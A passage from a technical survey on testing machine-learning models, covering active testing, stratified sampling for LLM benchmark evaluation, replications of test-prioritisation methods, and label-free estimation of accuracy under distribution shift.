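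Active testing failed in one case, when the large model with examples was both the target and the surrogate on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. With 200 labels, active testing's squared error was 2.3 times that of random sampling. The team traced the problem to wrong labels. They inspected the 136 reviews on which the model's loss was above 3 and found that 67% were mislabelled, as were 75% of the 45 with a loss above 5. When they removed all 136 from the pool of 10,000, the failure disappeared.

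The target and surrogate agreed confidently on these mislabelled reviews, so these reviews had a low chance of selection and a large weight. With 100 labels, one review with a loss of 5 and a weight of 10 adds 0.5 to the estimated loss, although the model's true average loss was 0.18. The 7B surrogate did not have this problem, probably because it was less certain about the mislabelled reviews. A tester can't remove such inputs in advance without labels, but can check whether one or two inputs account for most of an estimate.

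### Stratified sampling for written answers

Language models usually write out an answer instead of choosing from a short list of labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that active testing with LURE was no better than random sampling for such answers. Part of the problem is that uncertainty about individual words can be high just because the same answer can be phrased in several ways. But measuring uncertainty about meaning did not fix the problem. The surrogate's uncertainty was often low on questions that were difficult for the target, and LURE gave those questions large weights.

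Their method uses the surrogate to form groups, so no single question can get an extreme weight:

1. Ask the surrogate each question ten times, and group its answers by meaning.
2. Calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers with each meaning.
3. Put the questions on which all ten answers agree in one group, and divide the rest into four equal groups by entropy.
4. For each group, let p̄ be the average share of the most common answer. Give the group labels in proportion to its size times √(p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.75.
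5. Label random questions within each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its share of the pool.

If six of the ten answers mean A, three mean B and one means C, the entropy is 0.90 and the most common answer has a share of 0.6. Step 4 approximates Neyman allocation, which would use the true spread of right and wrong answers in each group. The approximation is cautious because the square root is never more than 0.5, so apart from rounding, no group's labelling rate is more than 1.67 times another's. In the earlier example, which gave equal numbers of labels to 1,000 uncertain and 9,000 confident inputs, the rates differed by a factor of nine.

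The team tested the method on four benchmarks, with 3,000 simulated runs for each setting. Two of the benchmarks contain exam questions from many subjects, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMBench has questions about images. The table gives the number of labels needed to reach the same squared error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Random sampling | Neyman method | Saving |
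|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5, 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5, 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen 3 VL, 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. Dividing the labels better between these groups would hardly increase it. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, and perfect knowledge of the spread in each group reduced it only to 82.8%, so further progress would have to come from better groups. Small differences here are partly noise, since with 100 labels the method appeared to beat the theoretical optimum.

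Saving a quarter of the labels is more useful when the tester needs many of them. On GPQA-Diamond, the method saves eight expert-checked questions, but the estimate is too imprecise for most decisions. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 30 random questions from a pool of 198 give a standard error of about five percentage points.

All four benchmarks have answers that a program can extract and compare with a key. Essays and advice are harder to group by meaning, and graders may disagree about them. Liu and colleagues leave these open-ended answers to future work.

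## Independent comparisons and replications of selection methods

Four studies tested selection methods designed by other teams, including many of those described so far. Some of their results contradict the original papers.

### Simple scores hold up

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) repeated the DeepGini experiments with code written without consulting the original. They compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings: 24 based on neuron coverage, 10 on surprise adequacy and 4 on uncertainty. Random choices in training can change the results, so they trained 100 networks for each of four datasets. The table gives APFD on ordinary test data, in percent. A random order would score about 50.

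| Dataset | Confidence | Margin | Entropy | DeepGini | Distance-based surprise | Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 92.5 | 38.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 76.7 | 41.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 61.2 | 48.6 |
| Film reviews | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 26.5 |

The replication confirmed that DeepGini beats coverage and surprise, but found no significant difference between DeepGini and plain confidence, which takes no extra work to compute. The four simple scores give equal results on the film reviews because that dataset has only two classes.

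Weiss and Tonella also changed the harder test data. The original experiments used adversarial images, on which DeepGini's APFD for digits was above 98%. Many attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so the network gives two classes similar probabilities and the image is easy to detect with an uncertainty score. On digits with more realistic damage, such as blur and noise, DeepGini's APFD was 87.8%. Stronger attacks can have the opposite effect. In the DuFP experiments, the simple scores did no better than a random order when half the data was adversarial.

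### Images built to defeat the scores

Uncertainty scores work only if a network tends to be less certain when it is wrong. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, built images that break this pattern. They took five image collections, with two networks for each, and used a genetic algorithm to adjust contrast, brightness, blur and noise. It searched for two kinds of image:

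- Correct but uncertain: the network gives the right answer, but its two likeliest classes are almost tied.
- Wrong but confident: the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, above 0.95 for the ten-class collections.

The team added one kind of image at a time to the ordinary test images, in a number equal to the labelling budget, which was 10% of the test set. The table gives the mispredictions found as a percentage of the budget or of all mispredictions, whichever is smaller, averaged over the ten networks. The last column gives the percentage of the added confident mispredictions that each method found.

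| Method | Ordinary images | Uncertain images added | Confident mispredictions added | Added mispredictions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 13 | 18 | 9 |
| Confidence | 70 | 9 | 45 | 0 |
| DeepGini | 69 | 14 | 45 | 0 |
| Distance-based surprise | 61 | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| PRIMA | 55 | 30 | 26 | 7 |

With the uncertain images added, ranking by confidence did worse than random selection. A score that puts all of these images first uses the whole budget on images the network classifies correctly. PRIMA's performance dropped less, perhaps because it checks whether small changes to the image or network alter the answer.

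DeepGini's score fell when the team added confident mispredictions because it found none of the new ones, though it still found about as many mispredictions as before. One network made 113 mispredictions on 10,000 digits, and DeepGini found 95% of them, or about 107. After the team added 1,000 confident mispredictions, DeepGini's result fell to 11% of a budget of 1,000, or about 110 mispredictions.

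The paper reports an average fall of 39.8% for this test, but that figure is too high because, for two methods, the fall is measured from higher scores than the paper gives for them on ordinary images. The average fall is about 26% when measured from the ordinary-image scores for every method.

The team searched for images on which the scores would fail, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how often they occur in practice. A tester can look for confident mispredictions by labelling a random sample of inputs.

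### Why the best search gives the worst estimate

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 selection methods on finding mispredictions, estimating accuracy and choosing data for retraining. They used 30 combinations of network and test set, 17 of them with some distribution shift, and four labelling budgets from 50 to 200 inputs. Five of the methods work only for classifiers, which left 1,640 scenarios.

One row of their results shows why distance-based surprise was the best method for finding mispredictions in classification but the worst for estimating accuracy. The test set contains 10,000 digits, half of them adversarial, and the network classifies 50.06% of the full set correctly. The accuracy column below is calculated from the average number of mispredictions among an average of 125 labelled inputs.

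| Method | Mispredictions found | Accuracy on the chosen inputs | Reported estimation error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.25 | 51.0% | 3.96 |
| Distance-based surprise | 125 | 0% | 50.06 |
| DeepGini | 118.25 | 5.4% | 45.10 |
| DeepEST | 107 | 14.4% | 36.44 |
| Neuron coverage | 1.75 | 98.6% | 48.36 |

Every input chosen by distance-based surprise was a misprediction, so the estimated accuracy was 0% and the estimation error equalled the network's true accuracy. Neuron coverage chose almost only inputs that the network predicted correctly, so it was bad for both finding mispredictions and estimating accuracy. Random sampling's error was almost exactly the 3.9 points expected from sampling theory for these budgets.

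Selection methods that found more mispredictions did not always find more faults. For one network that classified film reviews, distance-based surprise found 123 mispredictions on average, but they fell into only two clusters. Random sampling found 21 mispredictions, which fell into four clusters.

Selecting mispredicted inputs did not guarantee good retraining data. On malware data from 2018 and 2019, 96% and 100% of the inputs chosen by distance-based surprise were mispredictions, but retraining the detector on only these inputs lowered its accuracy by 23 and 28 points. Retraining on random inputs raised it by less than one point.

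Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing diverse inputs to estimate accuracy. In classification, selecting inputs with their two diversity measures gave average errors of 2.16 and 2.19 points, slightly worse than the 1.97 from random sampling. Random sampling is also much faster and provides a margin of error, so these results give little reason to prefer selecting for diversity.

Some of the published figures cannot be right. For example, the paper reports an accuracy of 57.28% for a malware detector on partly adversarial data, but an estimation error of 90.29 points for distance-based surprise on the same data. With that accuracy, no estimate between 0% and 100% could be off by more than 57.28 points. In another malware setting, the paper reports an average of 0.25 mispredictions for random sampling but 4.25 clusters of mispredictions, which is impossible because each cluster must contain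 at least one misprediction. These mistakes do not affect the digits example, where the figures are consistent.

### DeepEST without its weights

DeepEST's average error in classification was 22.68 points, far worse than random sampling's. DeepEST searches for mispredictions and uses weights meant to correct for that search. But Zhang and colleagues define every method's estimate as plain accuracy on the selected inputs, and their DeepEST results closely match an unweighted calculation.

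In the digits example, DeepEST's plain accuracy of 14.4% is 35.7 points below the true accuracy, and the reported error is 36.44 points. The two can differ slightly because the reported error is an average over four budgets. For three networks tested on ordinary digits, the same calculation gives errors of 25.3, 25.6 and 26.5 points, compared with reported errors of 25.6, 26.1 and 26.4.

The team therefore seems to have left out DeepEST's weights, though only its code could confirm this. If so, the 22.68 points measure how unrepresentative DeepEST's chosen inputs are and are not evidence about its weighted estimate. Zhang and colleagues suggest the error arises because DeepEST selects too many mispredictions, which the weights are meant to correct for.

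The results for steering angles fit this explanation. DeepEST chose about as many inputs with large errors as random sampling did (an average of 38.9 versus 38.3), and its estimation error was also close to random sampling's (1.95 versus 1.60 points).

### A replication with proper weights

Asgari and colleagues used the estimator that goes with each sampling method, so their study is a fairer test of DeepEST. They combined 12 sampling methods with seven selection scores, and added simple random sampling for comparison. They tested these on 17 language models, each trained for one of three programming tasks: recognising pieces of code that do the same thing (clones), finding security vulnerabilities, and finding code that its developers have marked as needing improvement (technical debt). The models' accuracy ranged from 42% to 99%.

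The table gives results for 200 labels, with confidence as the selection score. The error is the median across models of the root mean square error over 30 runs, in percentage points.

| Method | Clones: error | Clones: mispredictions | Debt: error | Debt: mispredictions | Vulnerabilities: error | Vulnerabilities: mispredictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 | 41 | 3.4 | 80 | 3.4 | 77 |
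| K-centre strata | 1.9 | 42 | 2.8 | 80 | 3.1 | 76 |
| Proportional draws | 2.6 | 44 | 3.2 | 89 | 3.7 | 83 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 | 76 | 8.2 | 102 | 8.5 | 95 |
| RHC sampling | 9.1 | 83 | 11.7 | 102 | 12.5 | 92 |

The weights clearly help DeepEST. On the clone task, the unweighted accuracy on its chosen inputs would have been about 18 points too low, while the weighted estimate had an error of 5.6 points. That is still more than twice the error of random sampling. With 200 labels, DeepEST was about as precise as random sampling with 30 to 40. The DeepSample comparison also found DeepEST worse than random sampling, so the favourable estimates in the original DeepEST paper may not hold for other models and data.

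DeepEST and RHC sampling found about twice as many mispredictions as random sampling on the clone task, but only 19% to 28% more on the other two tasks. The models for those two tasks were wrong so often that a random sample already contained many mispredictions.

RHC sampling's large estimation error contradicts DeepSample, which found no consistent difference between RHC and random sampling. The code may be the cause. RHC sampling and proportional draws both select inputs with probability roughly proportional to the selection score, so they should yield similar numbers of mispredictions. On the clone task they yielded 83 and 44 respectively, which suggests that the code converted scores to probabilities differently for the two methods.

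The best estimates came from two kinds of stratified sampling that Asgari and colleagues brought in from statistics. K-centre stratification works as follows:

1. Choose several inputs whose selection scores are as far apart as possible.
2. Put every other input in a group with the chosen input whose score is closest.
3. Label a random sample from each group, and combine the results as in any stratified sample.

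This method had a lower error than random sampling in all 21 combinations of task and score. Its squared error ranged from about 38% to about 94% of random sampling's, and the gains were smallest for vulnerabilities. A tester would not know in advance which score would work best.

Stratified sampling can give a worse estimate than random sampling. DeepSample's stratified method, which had been the most reliable in that paper, did worse than random sampling in all 12 combinations of the three tasks with an uncertainty score, but better in seven of the nine with a surprise score. A possible cause is its use of Neyman allocation, under which the wrong groups may get the labels if the scores are a poor guide to the spread within each group.

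The choice of estimator can also greatly affect the error. Asgari and colleagues applied both the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators to samples taken with the same design. With DeepGini as the score on the clone task, the Horvitz–Thompson error was 34.9 points and the Hájek error was 6.3. Across all 21 combinations, the Hájek estimator had the lower error in 10 and the higher error in 10, so it was not better in general, but it avoided the extreme error on the clone task.

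### Where the studies agree

In every study, uncertainty scores helped find mispredictions in ordinary test data. In classification, Zhang and colleagues found almost four times as many mispredictions with DeepGini as with random sampling. The choice between DeepGini and plain confidence made little difference in the replications by Weiss and Tonella and by Hu and colleagues.

Results for distance-based surprise conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that it beat DeepGini by a wide margin, but Weiss and Tonella found that DeepGini did better on all four datasets, and Hu and colleagues found that it did better on eight of ten networks. In the code study, DeepEST found more mispredictions on two tasks when it used surprise instead of confidence, but on vulnerabilities the surprise version found slightly fewer than random sampling.

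Part of the disagreement may come from how the teams measured success. Weiss and Tonella scored the whole list, Hu and colleagues the top tenth, and Zhang and colleagues only 50 to 200 inputs. But Zhang and colleagues' results on ordinary film reviews are surprisingly good. Across four networks, 93% to 99% of the reviews chosen by distance-based surprise were misclassified, compared with 48% to 55% for DeepGini. Each review is either positive or negative, so reversing the network's answers on the chosen reviews would make at least 93% of them correct. Another team should reproduce this result before testers rely on it.

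CES and PACE show no reliable advantage over random sampling. Zhang and colleagues' averages imply errors of about 3.3 points for CES and 3.6 for PACE in classification, both well above random sampling's. Hu and colleagues compared the three methods at 14 budgets on ten networks. When CES and PACE used the last hidden layer, as in their original papers, CES gave the best estimate in 49% of comparisons, random sampling in 49% and PACE in 3%. With the second-last layer, CES was best in 44%, random sampling in 38% and PACE in 19%. The best layer varied between networks, and a tester without labels cannot tell which one to use.

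The conflict between searching and estimating also recurs, but it depends on how the tester uses a score. Zhang and colleagues got their worst estimates when they labelled the inputs with the highest distance-based surprise. Asgari and colleagues used the same score to form k-centre groups on the technical-debt task, and their error was 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 for random sampling. Zhang and colleagues tested no stratified methods, so their good result for random sampling does not contradict Asgari and colleagues' result.

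K-centre stratification has much less independent support than random sampling. The only such support comes from one study, which tested its models on data from the same benchmarks they were trained on.

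## Experiments on estimating accuracy from one model's outputs

Random and stratified sampling both need labels from the operational set. Many researchers have tried to estimate accuracy without those labels, using only the network's outputs on that set and labelled source data to convert the outputs into an accuracy figure. No such method can work for every kind of shift, so a tester needs to know which shifts make each method fail and how large its errors are.

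### Average confidence

The simplest estimate that needs no labels is the network's average confidence on the test data. It equals the accuracy if the network is calibrated on the test data, meaning that a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right.

Without target labels, a tester can calibrate the network only on labelled source data. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax. Developers choose the T that makes confidence best match accuracy on the source data. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 but leaves the answer as "cat".

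Garg and colleagues measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy on new data, with and without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling cut the gap from 18.1 to 6.0 points on natural shifts of ImageNet, such as the rebuilt test set, and from 24.6 to 8.5 points on artificially corrupted photographs. It should bring the gap close to zero on the source data, so the remaining error comes mostly from the shift.

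When a model's confidence differs from its accuracy, the model is usually overconfident. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, found that raw confidence consistently overstated performance for both classifiers and networks that outline organs or lesions in medical scans.

### Difference of confidences

A network that is overconfident on the source will probably be overconfident on the target too. Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

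estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average confidence on source − average confidence on target)

Suppose a network has 92% accuracy and 97% average confidence on the source, and 93% average confidence on the target. Its confidence drops by four points, so the estimated target accuracy is 92 − 4 = 88%, compared with 93% from average confidence alone. The 88% estimate is correct if the network is overconfident by the same five points on both source and target.

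Average confidence and difference of confidences give the same estimate if average confidence equals accuracy on the source. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues, the two differed by less than a point in most settings after temperature scaling. For a model that hasn't been temperature-scaled, subtracting a constant from average confidence seems to be a weaker correction than temperature scaling. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues found an average error of 10.4 points for difference of confidences and 7.3 for temperature scaling over 197 shifts in three image tasks.

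### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, doesn't need confidence to be a true probability. It works as follows:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled source data that it was not trained on. Suppose it is 92%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 8% of the source inputs fall below.
3. Run the network on the unlabelled target inputs and count how many fall below the same threshold. Suppose it is 17%.
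4. Estimate the target accuracy as 100 − 17 = 83%.

The method can also use negative entropy in place of confidence.

The inputs below the threshold need not all be errors. Some right answers fall below it, and some wrong answers lie above it. The estimate is correct when these two groups are the same size, because

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = (wrong answers above the threshold − right answers below it) / N

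Step 2 makes the groups equal on the source, and ATC relies on their staying equal on the target.

Suppose a network recognises farm animals partly by the grass around them. It is right and confident on every photograph with grass. Of every 100 photographs without grass, it is wrong on 20, with 10 below the threshold and 10 above it, and right but below the threshold on another 10. Grass is missing from 400 of the 1,000 source photographs and 850 of the 1,000 target photographs. The last column adds a second change, in which 100 of the target photographs show a breed that was not in the training data and that the network confidently misclassifies.

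| Photographs out of 1,000 | Source | Target | Target with new breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, below threshold | 40 | 85 | 85 |
| Right, below threshold | 40 | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong, above threshold | 40 | 85 | 185 |
| Right, above threshold | 880 | 745 | 645 |
| ATC estimate | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| True accuracy | 92% | 83% | 73% |

ATC estimates accuracy exactly after the first change because only the proportions of two familiar groups have changed. It misses the second change completely because the new errors are all above the threshold, so ATC counts them as correct.

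Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy in a simple model of the first kind. Each input has one feature that always indicates the class and another, like the grass, that is only correlated with it. Only the strength of that correlation changes between source and target. If the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

### How well ATC worked

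The experiments covered images, product reviews and online comments. Four of the image collections came from BREEDS, a benchmark that merges ImageNet classes into broader ones. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on new pictures of those breeds or on pictures of other breeds. The table gives average estimation errors in percentage points for one network design, DenseNet121, after temperature scaling. The ATC column uses negative entropy.

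| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Entity-13, unfamiliar subgroups | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
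| Entity-30, unfamiliar subgroups | 26.3 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row. Its estimates were off by a few points on corrupted or newly collected images, but by 7 to 18 points on unfamiliar subgroups. An error of 18 points is too large for most decisions about whether to use a network. The larger errors on subgroups fit the farm example, since a network can easily be confident about a kind of animal it has never seen.

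ATC's error also depends on whether it uses confidence or entropy. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the error was 2.5 points with confidence and 4.9 with entropy. On the unfamiliar subgroups of Entity-13, it was 10.3 with confidence and 6.6 with entropy. A tester cannot tell from the unlabelled data which will do better.

### Predicting accuracy from the size of the shift

Another approach is to measure how far the target is from the source and learn from examples how much accuracy falls with distance. Deng and Zheng proposed the best-known version in 2021:

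1. Make many altered copies of the labelled test set, for example by rotating or recolouring its images.
2. Measure the network's accuracy on each copy.
3. Measure the Fréchet distance between the network's internal features on each copy and on the original. For a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from distance, and apply it to the unlabelled target.

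If the model's accuracy is 88% on copies at distance 10 and 78% on copies at distance 30, a straight line through these two points gives an estimate of 83% for a target at distance 20. This works if real changes affect accuracy the same way artificial ones do.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested this method in *Aries* on four networks and 13 types of image corruption. With a straight line and one alteration per copy, the average error was between 2.4 and 5.8 percentage points, depending on the network. With three alterations per copy, as in the original method, it was between 16 and 22 points. When they replaced the straight line with a neural network, the average error for one classifier was 147 points. Many of the predicted accuracies must therefore have been below 0% or above 100%, which can happen when a regression is used outside the range of its training examples.

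Garg and colleagues tried a similar correction on Living-17. They used labelled data from familiar subgroups to fit a straight line relating difference of confidences to true accuracy. On unfamiliar subgroups, this reduced the error of the accuracy estimate from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without such fitting.

A regression of this kind fits one network, so each new network needs its own. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, train a single evaluator for many:

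1. Run a pool of reference models on thousands of labelled data sets, recording each model's accuracy and three measures of distance from its training data.
2. Train a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distances and a context vector, a list of numbers that describes the particular model.
3. For a new model, run it on labelled reference data and adjust only its context vector.
4. Compute the three distances for the unlabelled target and predict the accuracy.

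On five image classifiers that were not in the pool, the evaluator's average error was 3.8 points, compared with 17.5 for ATC. But the evaluator was trained on a large collection of labelled shifts, while ATC uses only source labels. A simple method that averages the new model's accuracy on the most similar labelled sets is a fairer comparison, and its error was 9.7 points.

The evaluator also worked for models that write database queries. Its average error was 4.7 points for five language models, including GPT-5.1, whose text output was the only information available to it. The evaluator's accuracy depends on how well the reference pool covers the models under test. Its error rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points when the pool included fewer than a quarter of the tested designs.

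### Aries

Aries replaces a single confidence threshold with many groups of inputs. It assumes that a network is about equally accurate on inputs that lie equally far from its decision boundary, the border between one answer and another. It estimates that distance with dropout:

1. Run each labelled source input 50 times, switching off different random neurons each time, and record the share of runs that give the most common answer.
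2. Sort the inputs into groups by this share, and measure the accuracy in each group.
3. Sort the unlabelled target inputs in the same way.
4. For a first estimate, weight each group's source accuracy by its share of the target.
5. For a second, multiply the source accuracy by the share of target inputs with unanimous answers, divided by the same share on the source.
6. Average the two estimates.

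Suppose the answers are unanimous for 70% of source inputs, and the network is right on 98% of those and 70% of the rest. Its source accuracy is then 89.6%. On the target, only 60% of inputs get unanimous answers. The first estimate is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%, the second is 89.6% × 60/70 = 76.8%, and the final estimate is their average, 81.8%.

On the 13 types of corruption, Aries had an average error below one point for each of the four networks, much better than either of the two estimates it combines. The first estimate was too high in 48 of the 52 tests, and the second was too low in 48. For ResNet101 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the two were off by 7.1 and 7.2 points on average, and the final estimate by 0.3.

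Hu and colleagues found a likely reason why the first estimate is too high. When its answers were unanimous, one network was right on 99.6% of the original images but only 95.1% of the brightened ones. The network had become less accurate within a group, which also happens when ATC fails. Aries compensates with a second estimate that is too low, but the method doesn't ensure that the two errors are equal in size. If a shift produced many unanimous wrong answers, both estimates could be too high.

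Hu and colleagues report that Aries beat other label-free methods (Deng and Zheng's regression and fixed confidence thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9) in 50 of the 52 tests. They did not compare it with ATC, which fits its threshold to each network. For ResNet101, the 0.9 threshold gave an average estimate of about 1% when the true accuracy averaged 58%, so fixed thresholds were a very weak baseline.

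### Gradients, norms and transport

Later methods use more than the highest output probability. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly the target data would change the network if training continued on them. They label each input with the network's own answer if the network is confident, and at random if it is uncertain. They calculate the gradient for the last layer's weights, which gives the direction and size of the training step. Their score is the size of the average gradient over all inputs.

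For one input, the gradient for the weights of class k is (pₖ − yₖ) times the input's internal features, where yₖ is 1 for the assumed label and 0 for the others. An input with output (0.95, 0.05) keeps its first class as the label, so the multipliers are −0.05 and 0.05. An input with output (0.55, 0.45) might get the second class at random, giving multipliers of 0.55 and −0.55. Uncertain inputs can therefore add much more to the score than confident ones. Confident mistakes add almost nothing, and Xie and colleagues state that they assume most mistakes have low confidence.

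In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed scoring a network by the nuclear norm of its prediction matrix, which has one row of class probabilities for each input. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is large when the network is confident and spreads its answers over many classes. For four inputs and two classes, it is 2.83 if the network gives each class to two inputs with full confidence, 2 if it gives all four the same class with full confidence, and 1.41 if every output is (0.5, 0.5). The score can therefore help detect a network that confidently gives almost every input the same answer, but it would also be low if almost every input did belong to one class.

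Confidence optimal transport (COT) assigns a label to every target input so that the labels have the same frequencies as in the source. Of all such assignments, it chooses the one that gives the highest average probability to the assigned labels, and uses that average as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the source, and the network's probabilities of "cat" for four target photographs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Average confidence is 80%. COT has to label two of the photographs as dogs, and it chooses the last two because they have the highest dog probabilities, 0.2 and 0.4. The estimate is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4)/4 = 60%. COT's estimate can never be higher than average confidence, which uses the most probable label for every input.

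COT corrects overconfidence when a shift makes the network predict some classes too often. If those classes are actually more common in the target data, the correction is wrong. A variant, COTT, sets a threshold on the cost of each assignment, as ATC does on confidence.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests POT, a method that compares the model's outputs with the class frequencies in the training data. Most of POT's estimates of the error rate were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. They were less sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted classes than estimates based on average confidence.

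### Correlation is not accuracy

The gradient score and the nuclear norm are not percentages, so converting either into an accuracy estimate requires labelled test sets that show which accuracy goes with which score. Xie and colleagues judge the gradient score by how closely it correlates with true accuracy across test sets, and report better results than eight other methods on 11 benchmarks.

Suppose a score is 10, 20 and 30 on three sets of blurred images, and the network's accuracy on them is 85%, 75% and 65%. The score and accuracy are perfectly correlated, and accuracy equals 95 minus the score. On images from new hospitals, the correlation might also be perfect, but accuracy might equal 80 minus the score. A tester who used the first formula for a new hospital with a score of 20 would estimate 75% when the true accuracy was 60%.

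Even a score in percentage points can correlate perfectly with accuracy and still be a poor estimate of it, for example if it is always 15 points too high. A correlated score can help a tester decide which of 20 cameras to inspect first, if accuracy falls with the score in the same way for all of them. But to decide whether a network meets a 90% accuracy requirement, the tester needs to know the estimate's error in percentage points.

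### Results from 2026

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods on 18 groups of shifts, using networks saved at different stages of training. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The ATC column again uses negative entropy. The satellite images come from new regions and later years.

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
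|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from other collections | 2.0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 14.2 | 14.2 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Satellite images | 4.0 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar subgroups | 22.1 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar subgroups | 19.5 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
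| Average of all 18 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

COTT had the lowest average of the methods that use only the network under test. The team's method, which also uses a second model, averaged 6.5. No method in the table was best everywhere, and COTT did worst on the satellite images. This may be because it relies on source class frequencies, and some types of building are more common in some regions than in others.

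The ranking of the two methods on digits is the reverse of that reported by Garg and colleagues, who found an error of 14.8 points for average confidence and 3.5 for ATC. Both teams tested on the same three outside datasets but used different network designs. A method's ranking can therefore depend on the network as well as the distribution shift.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Li, Zhao and colleagues set up the methods. One of their "natural shifts" is the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set, which comes from the same distribution as the training images. A method fitted to held-out source data should estimate accuracy there to within a point or two, but the methods in the table had errors of 12 to 13 points. The team may have fitted them to images that the networks had trained on, where accuracy is unusually high, but only the code could confirm this.

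Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues try to improve the older methods by calibrating each predicted class separately. This helps when some classes are rare, because networks tend to be overconfident when predicting common classes and underconfident when predicting rare ones. For example, if a skin-lesion network is right on 95% of its "harmless mole" answers and 60% of its "melanoma" answers, class-wise ATC sets a separate threshold for each class, so that 5% of the "harmless mole" answers and 40% of the "melanoma" answers fall below their thresholds. If the network predicts melanoma more often on the target data, the estimate reflects those answers' lower accuracy.

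Over the 197 shifts, separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and from 4.5 to 2.9 with temperature scaling. Averaging three methods gave an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Estimates of measures other than accuracy were much worse. For the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, the average error was still 14.8 points. An estimate that imprecise would be of little help to a hospital that cares most about missed melanomas.

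Class-wise calibration also helps when the class frequencies change greatly, but the error can remain large. It reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points on a version of CIFAR-10 whose target data contained only the two rarest training classes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend their tool mainly for changes in scanner or imaging procedure, when the patients are similar and the labelling rules are unchanged. For more severe shifts, they advise labelling a small target sample to check the calibration.

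### What benchmark results leave out

Most of these experiments use artificially damaged images. Only 7 of the 197 shifts were real, each a collection of skin images from another source, and all 13 of the Aries shifts were artificial. Blurring a photograph usually leaves its correct label unchanged and makes the network less confident, and these methods work best under those conditions. The 52 Aries tests also reused the same two sets of 10,000 images, so they provide much less evidence than 52 separate shifts would.

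Benchmark inputs normally all belong to one of the network's classes, but a plant-identification app in use will receive photographs of toys and dinner plates, for which any class it predicts is wrong. Several changes can also happen together, like the fall in listening and the database error in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

Choosing a method by its benchmark results makes it look better than it is. Suppose ten methods all have a true average error of 6 points, and chance moves each measured result up or down by about 1 point. The lowest of the ten results will average about 4.5 points, although the method that produced it is no better than the others.

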